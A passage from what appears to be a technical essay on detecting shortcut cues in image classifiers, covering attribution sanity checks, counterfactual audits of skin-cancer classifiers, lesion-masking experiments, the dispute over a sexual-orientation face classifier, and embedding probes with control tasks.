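To compare methods, Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels in order of their supposed importance, plotted the network's falling score, and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means the method was better at finding pixels that mattered. On ResNet50, RISE reached 0.108, LIME 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and occlusion 0.142. The test probably favours RISE a little, since it removes pixels much as RISE does. LIME and Grad-CAM scored almost the same, so an outsider without weights doesn't seem to lose much by having to use LIME instead of Grad-CAM.

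Petsiuk and colleagues also explain why it is wrong to grade a map by how well it matches the object in the picture. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a correct map highlights the road. Similarly, a skin classifier's map isn't necessarily correct just because it highlights the lesion.

### Tests on networks with a known shortcut

Researchers can test whether attribution finds shortcuts by building a network that has one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin did this with their deliberately bad snow detector. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten images.

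| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large improvement, though there was no comparison group that only looked at the pictures twice. Snow is also an easy case, because it is visible and fills a region of its own, and nearly half the students had thought of it without help.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced a more basic test: replace the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and see whether the map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't show what the network learned. A companion test retrains the network on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the weights or the training data. *Revisiting Sanity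 Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how general this result is. On images built from two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, so whether a method passes depends partly on the task. Methods that work from queries are less likely to produce maps that don't depend on the weights, because they compute the map from the network's outputs alone.

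The most informative test for claims about shortcuts is by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every training image of one category. To find out which networks relied on the added feature, they inserted it into images that the network had put in other categories and counted how many moved to the category that had the feature in training. They classed a network as relying on the feature if more than 85% of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

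Next they compared each network's maps for tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They measured the match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and far below 0.1 for two random ones.

| | Hand X-rays: relies on tag | Hand X-rays: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
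| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network didn't. On the dog photographs the difference between the two cases almost disappeared, and the plain gradient highlighted the tag more when the network didn't rely on it.

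A likely reason is that tags, like rulers, have sharp edges and strong contrast. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) train a melanoma classifier on dermatoscope images and use its attribution maps to locate the lesion, but they first have to suppress the rulers, which otherwise dominate the maps. They describe rulers as high-contrast structures that attract both the classifier and the attribution method. A map of the Stanford network with a highlighted ruler would therefore be poor evidence on its own for Novoa's account, because a network that didn't rely on rulers might produce nearly the same map.

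None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it. When the shortcut was unknown, the methods did poorly on every kind of shortcut. On images without the tag, the maps of a normal network differed from those of a network that relied on the tag, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But someone who has only one of the two networks can't make this comparison.

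Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations of dog classifiers to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each classifier. Some participants were warned that there might be a shortcut. For classifiers that relied on one, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning. The maps made people hesitate but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw explanations from TCAV, the concept method that gave colour the highest possible score in a network that didn't rely on it. TCAV needs the network's internal values, so someone who can only query the network can't use it.

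*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that this conclusion is too bleak, and proposes a measure by which some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. For an outsider, the 2022 experiments still support using maps from images that contain the suspected cue, for the category the cue is supposed to favour, along with maps from a network known not to rely on the cue, if one is available.

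### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some of these failures have a mathematical explanation. An attribution method is complete if the attributions for an image add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. The Shapley values in the ruler example meet this condition, since 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9 − 0.2. When the score is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature an attribution that depends only on that feature's effect. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their users generally consider strengths.

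Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these properties come at a price. Suppose somebody uses the attributions to decide whether a network responds to changes in a feature near a given image. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its numbers,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the share of responsive networks that the reader identifies, and specificity the share of unresponsive ones, both in the worst case. A coin toss scores ½ on each and already reaches this limit.

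A network with a single input shows how this can happen. Let the input be the brightness of a patch, from 0 to 1, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 0.8 in the photograph. By completeness, the attribution equals the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. If the score rises from 0.3 at brightness 0 to 0.5 at brightness 0.6 and stays there, the attribution is 0.2, although brightening or darkening the patch a little has no effect. Another network's score starts at 0.5, falls to 0.1, returns to 0.5 at brightness 0.8, and reaches 0.7 at 0.95. Its attribution is zero, although a slightly brighter patch would raise the score considerably.

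The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, so it does not rule out using attribution to test claims about rulers when the baseline is the same photograph with the ruler removed and the gap filled in. If the whole ruler is treated as one feature, completeness makes its attribution equal to the difference in score between the two photographs. The attribution is then correct, but only because it equals the result of a paired edit.

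Because a worst case may be rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of three standard image collections and tested whether attributions could identify the pixels the output was most sensitive to. Five methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, such as credit records, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image result may be too pessimistic for rulers, because each feature in the test was a single pixel and a ruler covers thousands.

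Their own recommendation is to define the question precisely and then query the network repeatedly. For one pixel, trying n random values detects a responsive network with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of values, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten pixels that may matter in any combination, the number rises to about 20,000. A claim about a ruler doesn't require every combination, only the ruler present and the ruler gone.

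*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features occur together, no ranking that decides between every pair of them can be both faithful to each network and stable across equally accurate networks. For example, doctors in a clinic may use rulers and ink marks on the same lesions. Training can then produce equally accurate networks, one relying more on the ruler and another more on the ink. A faithful ranking has to put the ruler first for one network and the ink first for the other, so it can't be the same for both.

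Someone checking a claim about one particular network can do without stability, since the claim concerns only that network. The theorem matters more to anyone who takes a ranking from one network and assumes it holds for another trained on the same data.

### Why a map shows where and not what

If an attribution map correctly highlights a lesion, the network may be responding to the lesion's colour, border, texture, size or number of shades. These all occupy the same pixels, so covering those pixels removes all of them at once.

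Properties of the whole picture are even harder to show on an attribution map. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of patches explains its answer, because every patch is sepia. Suppose a pink tint raises a network's score by 0.2, spread evenly over 100 patches. Greying one patch lowers the score by 0.002, so the map is the same everywhere, and most people would take that to mean the network had found nothing in particular.

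DeGrave and colleagues tried Expected Gradients, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM before choosing another approach. They could conclude from the maps only that the classifier may focus on the lesion, and not always, depending on the method. Even the location is approximate. The lesion outlines that Attia and Mukherjee derived from attribution maps overlapped with dermatologists' outlines by 0.42, measured as the shared area divided by the total area of the two. The mismatch could mean that the classifier uses some of the surrounding skin or that the maps are imprecise, and the maps can't show which.

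The small number of published maps is also a problem, because each map explains only one prediction. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) points out that several groups who built COVID-19 detectors published between one and three maps each. Even Esteva and colleagues published only nine.

### Generating the difference: an audit of five skin classifiers

A counterfactual image is a realistic variant of a photograph, changed so that the classifier gives a different output. If darkening a mole and adding brown spots to the surrounding skin changes the output from "benign" to "malignant", a person can see and name what changed. A paired edit is a counterfactual made by hand. For their audit, DeGrave and colleagues trained a program to generate counterfactuals, so that they could identify cues from the classifier's behaviour instead of from an investigator's suspicions.

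The audit covered DeepDerm, the 2018 version of ModelDerm, the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and SIIM-ISIC, the auditors' name for a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma contest. For each classifier, the auditors trained one image generator on dermatoscope images from the ISIC archive and another on ordinary photographs from the Fitzpatrick17k collection, ten in all. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor.

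The generator receives a photograph and a target score, given as one of ten ranges from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. During training, three penalties shape what it produces:

- Realism: a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell generated images from real photographs, and the generator pays a penalty when the discriminator succeeds.
- Target: the generator pays when the classifier's score for the new image misses the target.
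- Similarity: the program feeds the new image back in with the original score as the target, and the generator pays for any difference between the result and the original photograph.

DeGrave and colleagues gave the first two penalties a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 3. The method's inventors had suggested 100 for the third, but at that weight the changes were too slight for people to see.

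The audit required the weights because of the target penalty. To find which changes raise the score, the training program must trace the gradient from the classifier's output back to the pixels. DeGrave and colleagues had to rewrite one of ModelDerm's preprocessing steps because the original version had no usable gradient.

DeGrave and colleagues also fixed a flaw in the original method that could make an association look like reliance. The discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had a similar score. The generator could pass this comparison by adding anything that tends to accompany a high score, whether or not the classifier responds to it. To demonstrate this, they took a classifier trained on images without red dots, then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. The old method altered the dot, as if the classifier relied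 on it. Their version compares generated images with real images of every kind, and it did not change the dot. With the old method, a ruler that merely accompanied cancer could have shown up as a cue.

For each photograph, the generator produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version. The researchers compared these with each other rather than with the original, in case the generator left traces in every image it made. They kept a pair only if the classifier put the two versions on opposite sides of its threshold and two dermatologists found no obvious flaws in either version. This left 100 dermatoscope images and 92 ordinary photographs. They used the same 192 images for all five classifiers, which gave 960 pairs.

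The two dermatologists then worked through the pairs separately, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which image that classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they judged which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences, at first in their own words. After 100 pairs each, the team grouped these descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

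Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. Several other cues were also ones that dermatologists use: a larger number of colours, irregular networks of pigment, and, chiefly for SIIM-ISIC, a bluish-white veil over the lesion. Others had little to do with the lesion:

- Hair on the surrounding skin usually went with "benign" in dermatoscope images but sometimes with "malignant" in ordinary photographs.
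- Brown spots on the surrounding skin pushed some classifiers towards "malignant" and others towards "benign".
- More prominent skin grooves went with "benign" for Scanoma and ModelDerm.
- Darker surrounding skin went with "malignant" in ordinary photographs for all five. The generated images don't reveal whether this is a response to skin tone, to lighting or to both.
- A pinker picture overall changed the answers of most classifiers, in different directions.

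The last two are exactly the kind of cue that a saliency map misses.

The audit can identify a dependence without explaining where it came from. In the Stanford HAI article *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a classifier's training images may have included many melanomas on hairy skin. This is a guess about data she may not have seen, and it would explain only the cases in which hair made the classifier more likely to answer "malignant".

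### Checking one finding by shifting colours

The images in a generated pair usually differ in several ways, so DeGrave and colleagues wanted to confirm at least one cue by changing it alone. They chose colour, which a formula can shift without changing anything else. They converted all 20,260 of their ISIC images to a colour system that separates brightness from hue, moved the hue a fixed distance in various directions, converted the images back, and ran the original and shifted versions through each classifier.

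Pinker images got lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, in agreement with the audit. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17, for DeepDerm. That is big enough to change many decisions, and a camera's white balance could cause a similar shift.

How often the dermatologists noticed a cue is a poor guide to how strongly a classifier responds to it. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, but DeepDerm's score moved the most when only the colour changed. The frequencies also depend on how many images a cue applies to, which changes the generator makes easily, and what a person can see. A finding from generated images is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test with a controlled edit. The colour shift provided that test for pinkness, but DeGrave and colleagues know of no equally clean way to add, say, an irregular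 pigment network, so most of the other cues are supported only by the generated pairs.

### Rulers, and classifiers whose weights stay private

The audit appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. The text of the May 2023 preprint mentions ruler markings only as an example of foreign objects found in dermatoscope images, not as a cue for any of the five classifiers.

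Rulers may have influenced the classifiers without appearing in the main results, which show only the ten cues with the highest combined rank across all the classifiers. A cue that mattered a good deal to one classifier could fall outside that list. Rulers were also less likely to make the list because few images contain them. Based on the rough count of measures in the ISIC archive, only about 5 to 13 of the 100 dermatoscope images would have had a ruler for the generator to remove. Adding a ruler would change the image a lot, and the similarity penalty discourages large changes when a smaller one, such as darkening the lesion, would do. If the generator had drawn only part of a ruler, the dermatologists might have seen it as a flaw and discarded the image pair. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the method provides little information about features that seldom appear in the images.

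Even a clear result on rulers would have concerned DeepDerm, not the Stanford network itself.

Outsiders also cannot run the audit on many withheld networks. Some developers refused to supply any weights, and ModelDerm's developers withheld those of their latest version because they had commercial plans. The developers of the two smartphone apps had published neither weights nor training procedure, but the apps run on the phone itself, so DeGrave and colleagues unpacked the Android installation files and found the networks inside. Before accepting that a network is withheld, an outsider should check whether downloadable software contains a copy of it.

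An outsider who can only query the network can still make a weaker kind of counterfactual. DeGrave describes CycleGANs, programs that learn to turn one kind of image into another without reference to any particular classifier. An outsider could sort a large public collection by the network's answers, train a CycleGAN to turn "benign" images into "malignant" ones, and look at what changes. But the red dot problem returns, because the CycleGAN will alter everything that differs between the two groups, including features the network doesn't respond to. Each change would therefore need its own paired edit to test whether the network relies on it.

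### Explanations in words

Instead of using these methods, a user can ask a chatbot that accepts images why it called a mole malignant. The answer is often fluent and specific, but the model produces it in the same way as the diagnosis, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that determined the diagnosis.

An outsider can use the tools of the previous section to measure how well a model's written explanations match what it relies on. Suppose adding a ruler to photographs of 100 moles changes the model's diagnosis for 20 of them, and the explanation mentions the ruler in only 3 of those 20. The explanations then left out a cue that changed the diagnosis in 17 of 20 cases. The model can also make the opposite error, citing the ruler for moles whose diagnosis stays the same without it. A chatbot may give different answers to the same picture, so each version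 needs several runs. The question should not mention rulers, or the model may bring them up only because the user did.

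## Showing that a cue was available: simpler predictors and probes of embeddings

An outsider who can't query a network may still be able to measure how useful a suspected cue would have been to it. The usual way is to build a simpler predictor that gets the cue and little else, and see how well it predicts the label. If it does well, a network trained on the same kind of images could have gained accuracy from the cue, but this doesn't show that the network did.

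If the cue is either present or absent, the simpler predictor needs no training. When a ruler appears in a share p₁ of the malignant photographs and a share p₀ of the benign ones, diagnosing by the ruler alone gives

AUC = ½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2

For the presence of a ruler to predict malignancy with an AUC of 0.71, rulers would have to be 42 percentage points more common beside malignant lesions than beside benign ones. If the cue is vaguer, such as everything in the picture except the lesion, an outsider has to train a network on it to measure how well it predicts malignancy.

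### Skin images without the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) hid the lesion in 2,594 dermatoscope images from the ISIC archive. They made three versions of the collection and trained a separate network on each. In the first, the lesion was solid black but its outline was still visible. In the second, a black box covered the outline too. In the third, the box measured at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 image. They tested each network on images altered in the same way as its training images. They also tested the ISIC networks on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

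A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training images, so that every picture had the same background. The table gives the AUCs.

| What the network could see | ISIC images | Atlas images | ISIC images, background erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 |
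| Outline of the lesion and surroundings | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 |
| Surroundings only, box fitted to the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 |
| Surroundings only, box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 |

With most of the picture covered, the network still did far better than guessing. Bissoto and colleagues found this shocking because the network beat a benchmark of 0.67 set by 157 German dermatologists. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the dermatologists judged 100 other images and, unlike the network, had not learned the quirks of this collection.

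The black boxes also revealed the size and position of the lesion, because each box was centred on the lesion and a lesion too big for the standard box got a larger one. With the background erased, a network that got the fitted box saw little more than a black rectangle, yet it reached 0.670 (last column), as high as the dermatologists. Size and position are therefore quite informative in these images. Size is a legitimate sign of melanoma, but Bissoto and colleagues point out that nobody photographs lesions at a consistent scale, so size in the picture is an unreliable guide to size on the skin.

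With the large box, erasing the background lowered the AUC from 0.711 to 0.598, so something in the visible margin predicted the diagnosis in addition to the rectangle. It could be a ruler, the camera, or the skin itself, for instance if melanoma patients were older.

Trivedi (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, thought the rectangular boxes were too crude and used masks that kept the lesion's shape. Dermatologists consider shape important, but networks trained on images that showed it did no better than networks trained without any clinically meaningful information. Trivedi takes this as a strong sign that spurious correlations guide the networks. The result is certainly evidence that shape added little to the information already in the surroundings.

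None of these results shows what the network in the top row used, because each row describes a different network. We cannot attribute 0.711 of the 0.863 to the surroundings, or the 0.048 that the whole-image network lost when the background was erased, because many melanomas may be recognisable both from the lesion and from its surroundings. A network given both could rely mostly on the surroundings, even though a network given only the lesion does nearly as well.

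In the table, the whole-image network did much better than any network that couldn't see inside the lesion, so it almost certainly used the inside to some extent.

### X-rays without the lungs

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, removing most of the lungs, and trained networks to detect COVID-19 from the outer part alone. The results were similar to those for whole X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, and the edges of an X-ray are enough to tell the collections apart. DeGrave and colleagues later examined the same arrangement with external tests.

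If a network does about as well without the lungs as with them, high accuracy on those images is no evidence that a network can detect COVID-19. This is a serious objection to the papers that reported such accuracies, whatever their networks relied on. But Maguolo and Nanni tested their own networks, so a network from one of those papers might still have used the lungs.

### Counting rulers, ink and dark corners

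Something in the surroundings of a skin lesion predicts the diagnosis, and rulers are an obvious candidate. Bissoto and colleagues checked the 2,594 ISIC images and the 872 Atlas images by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches stuck to the skin. All seven correlated only modestly with malignancy.

Perhaps the networks combined many weak cues into a strong one. Bissoto and colleagues think it more likely that the networks used differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. If so, counting visible objects won't reveal them.

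A network also has to be able to detect a cue before it can use it. When Bissoto and colleagues trained networks to detect rulers, the AUC was 0.982 on whole ISIC images and 0.881 with 90% of the picture covered. On Atlas images it was 0.703, so even rulers may look different enough in another collection to be hard to recognise.

To see what networks do when the association is strong, they built "trap sets" by dividing the images so that the artefacts went with one diagnosis in training and the other in testing. A network trained this way had an AUC of 0.526 on the trap test, barely better than guessing, but 0.785 on the Atlas images. It had evidently learned to use the artefacts. In the ordinary collection, where the correlations are modest, using them would have helped much less.

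Two recent projects have counted artefacts on a larger scale. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) found rulers in 20.3% of 19,000 images from ISIC 2019, a collection used for a public contest. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) examined all 25,331 images in the contest's training set and found rulers in 3,445 (13.6%), ink in 621 (2.5%) and dark corners in 9,187 (36.3%). The ruler percentages differ partly because the projects examined different numbers of images, and perhaps because *DermArtifactDB* counted a ruler even if only one tick mark was visible.

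Both projects give totals for the whole collection, but checking a claim about a shortcut requires separate counts for malignant and benign lesions. Anyone could produce these in a few minutes by combining the labels published by Gómez-Martínez and colleagues, which are listed by image name, with the public diagnoses for ISIC 2019. The result would replace the very rough count from 2019, though it too would reveal little about the Stanford team's own images.

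The totals still show the risk of mixing collections. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found dark corners in 92.0% of the images in PH2, a Portuguese collection, but in only 1.7% of the images in Derm7pt, which comes from the Atlas. If a developer took all the melanomas from PH2 and all the moles from Derm7pt, dark corners alone would give an AUC of 0.95.

### A classifier of sexual orientation

The best-known dispute over simpler predictors concerns faces. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating website. They ran each photograph through VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise people, and took its embedding. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula based on a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, to predict whether the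 person was looking for a partner of the same sex.

Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person, the classifier picked out the gay person 81% of the time for men and 71% for women (AUCs of 0.81 and 0.71). With five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. People who judged the same photographs were right 61% and 54% of the time.

Wang and Kosinski accepted that grooming played a part, but said the classifier also used fixed features of the face. Gay men in their sample tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and lesbians tended to have larger jaws than straight women. They linked this to a theory that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and the face. Their main evidence was a separate classifier that saw only the positions of points on the face. With five photographs per person,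 it reached 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. With the outline of the face alone, it reached 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

### The survey

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, suspected that presentation explained most of this. They noticed that the average of the straight women's faces seemed to wear eyeshadow but the lesbians' did not, and that glasses were visible only on the gay and lesbian averages. To find out whether such differences were real, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions.

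Straight women did wear more eyeshadow. Gay men and lesbians were more likely to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them, which suggests a difference in taste rather than eyesight. Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than gay men of that age to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Straight men also worked outdoors more often, which would explain why their average face was darker, a difference that Wang and Kosinski had suggested was due to testosterone.

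The survey team then built a predictor for women. If only one woman in a pair wears eyeshadow, it predicts that she is the straight one, and otherwise it picks at random. It is right 63% of the time, which by the formula above means that eyeshadow was about 26 percentage points more common among the straight women. Adding six more questions, on make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised its accuracy to 70%, almost the same as the network's 71%.

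Height, by contrast, is an example of a real difference between groups that is almost useless for telling individuals apart. Women over six feet made up 2% of the lesbians and 0.5% of the straight women, but guessing that the taller of two women was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

The survey is good evidence that presentation alone could support an AUC of about 0.7 for women. That removes the main reason for thinking the network must have used something deeper than presentation. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues didn't test the network, and their respondents were not the people in the photographs. Two predictors that are each right 70% of the time can be right about different people. The researchers also had no comparable figure for men, for whom the network was considerably more accurate.

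Makeup and glasses can't explain the results of the classifier that used only points on the face. The survey team proposed camera angle as an explanation. A photograph taken from slightly below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, and one taken from above does the reverse. If straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high, their jaws and foreheads would seem to differ even if their skulls were identical. In the average faces, the nostrils are more prominent for straight men and lesbians, which fits this idea, but nobody had measured the angles.

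### The replication

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) did measure them. For this master's thesis in Pretoria, Leuner collected 20,910 photographs from dating sites, without restricting race or country, and trained new classifiers by the same methods. He also trained a classifier whose only input was a face blurred to 5 by 5 pixels, or 75 numbers, in which no eyes, nose or mouth are visible. The table gives AUCs for one photograph per person.

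| Predictor | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original study: network | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Original study: human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Survey: seven answers | – | 0.70 |
| Survey: eyeshadow only | – | 0.63 |
| Replication: network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Replication: points on the face | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Replication: 25 blurred pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Predictions from the blurred pixels were as accurate as those from the points on the face. A good part of the accuracy could therefore be obtained from the colours of the face and its immediate background, whether or not the hormone theory is correct.

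Leuner also tested three of the survey team's suggestions. He selected photographs so that beards were equally common among gay and straight men, retrained the classifier, and got an AUC of about 0.67, against 0.68 before. Doing the same for glasses changed the result just as little. So a classifier can reach this accuracy in men without relying on beards or glasses, though one trained on unbalanced photographs might still use them.

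He concluded too quickly that the camera angle didn't matter because he found only weak correlations with sexual orientation. The largest was 0.16, for how far men tilted their heads to the side. If the angles follow bell curves of equal width, that correlation would give an AUC of about 0.59 from head tilt alone, compared with 0.68 for the network. The vertical angle, the one in dispute, had a correlation of 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men, or AUCs of roughly 0.56 and 0.52. But he had already discarded photographs with a vertical angle of more than 10 degrees, which would have hidden part of any difference.

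The only test that altered a face used three pairs of portraits of survey team members, who had photographed themselves with and without glasses, from different angles, and with different make-up or facial hair. All three of Leuner's classifiers gave both portraits in each pair the same label. Leuner calculated the probability of this happening by chance as 1 in 512, which assumes that each classifier labels every photograph independently and at random, but two portraits of one person are far too alike for that assumption to hold. The scores might also have changed considerably without changing any label, and six photographs are too few to show much.

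His photographs also came from different sources for different groups. All the straight people came from one website, while more than 90% of the photographs he downloaded of gay men and lesbians came from two other sites, one for each group. If the final selection kept a similar mix, a classifier could have gained accuracy by recognising the website, for example from its image compression. This fault, which the early COVID-19 collections shared, could explain some of the success of predicting from blurred pixels.

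### The reply, and a later study

In *Author Note*, last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang answer their critics in general terms. They agree that gay and straight people differ in grooming, but give several other reasons to think the classifier used fixed features. The outline of the face was enough to classify people fairly well. Heat maps showed that the classifier relied mainly on the face and not on the background. And VGG-Face had learned to recognise the same person in different photographs, which should make it rely on features that don't change.

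The argument from the face's outline is the best of these, but the replication weakened it. In the original study, the outline predicted at least as well as any other part of the face, but in Leuner's photographs it was among the worst predictors and the eyes were the best. The camera angle also changes the outline. The heat maps don't help, because glasses, beards and make-up are on the face too.

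The argument from VGG-Face's training can be tested directly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report an experiment in which Tom White trained a classifier on VGG-Face's output to tell happy faces from neutral ones, and it was right 92% of the time. Another classifier picked out the faces turned to the right in 576 test images without error. The embedding therefore contains information about expression and pose, which the sexual orientation classifier could have used.

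*Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (Dawei Wang, 2022), the most thorough later study, covered more and more of each photograph until only a thin border of background remained. Even this border predicted sexual orientation better than chance, as did three numbers giving the overall brightness of red, green and blue. Kosinski and Wang list this study as a successful replication. It did replicate the prediction, but it also made fixed facial features less necessary as an explanation.

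Kosinski and Wang's warning about privacy holds whether the software uses the shape of someone's jaw or their glasses, because people are at risk if ordinary software can guess their sexual orientation from a profile picture at all. As they say, many choices about grooming are unconscious and hard to change. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object more broadly to the habit of stripping the social context from what such studies measure.

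Neither side has shown what the original classifier relied on. The critics showed that its accuracy didn't require fixed features. To go further, someone would have to photograph the same people with and without make-up or glasses and from several angles, then compare the classifier's scores on far more than three pairs of photos.

### Comparing mistakes

With query access, an outsider can at least check whether a network and a simpler predictor make the same mistakes. Suppose each misclassifies 30 of 100 benign lesions. If their mistakes were unrelated, about nine lesions (30% of 30) would be misclassified by both. If 25 are, the network probably responds to something the simpler predictor also uses.

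This is most useful for predictors such as the blurred face, which offer no single cue to split the results by. It still doesn't prove that a network relies on the cue, because the benign lesions with rulers tend to be hard for any network.

### How a probe works

Some developers keep a network's weights private but let customers submit images and receive embeddings. Customers then train a small final step on those embeddings for their own task. Wang and Kosinski did essentially this with VGG-Face, so their classifier is a probe, and its accuracy shows that VGG-Face's embeddings encode something that predicts sexual orientation.

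To find out whether an embedding encodes rulers, the outsider collects photographs with and without one, submits them all, and stores the embedding z of each. A linear probe turns z into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

where w · z is the weighted sum of the embedding's numbers and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [ c × log p + (1 − c) × log(1 − p) ]

over the training photographs, where c is 1 if there is a ruler and 0 if there is none. The outsider then measures the probe's accuracy on photographs that it hasn't seen.

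That last step is essential because a linear probe on an embedding of 2,048 numbers can normally fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 2,049 photographs. Shrinking the embedding first reduces this risk. Leuner, for example, compressed VGG-Face's 4,096 numbers to 500 and also penalised large weights.

The diagnosis can also predict a ruler, as it did for the cropped photographs in the imaginary clinic, so the outsider should check the probe's accuracy separately for malignant and benign lesions.

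### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this in probes trained to predict a word's part of speech from a language model's internal values. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising individual words and remembering their labels. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

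Suppose a linear probe predicts the real property with 92% accuracy and random labels with 60%, so its selectivity is 32 percentage points. A larger probe might reach 94% and 90%, a selectivity of only 4 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on the real property, but its result is much weaker evidence about the embedding, because it can learn random labels almost as well.

Photographs rarely repeat exactly, as words do, but the same patient may appear in several. To test whether a probe recognises patients, an outsider can give each patient a random label, split each patient's photographs between the training and test sets, and check whether the probe predicts the test labels better than chance.

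The replication of the face study could have used this check. Leuner describes dividing the photographs at random into 20 parts and testing on each in turn, but mentions no step to keep one person's photographs together. By his counts, about four in ten photographs show someone who appears in another. VGG-Face is designed to recognise people, so the classifier could sometimes have recognised a person from the training photographs and repeated their label. This might have inflated the reported AUCs, especially those for people with three photographs each (0.78 for men and 0.88 for women). The simplest remedy is to keep all of a person's photographs in the same part.

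### Google's chest X-ray model

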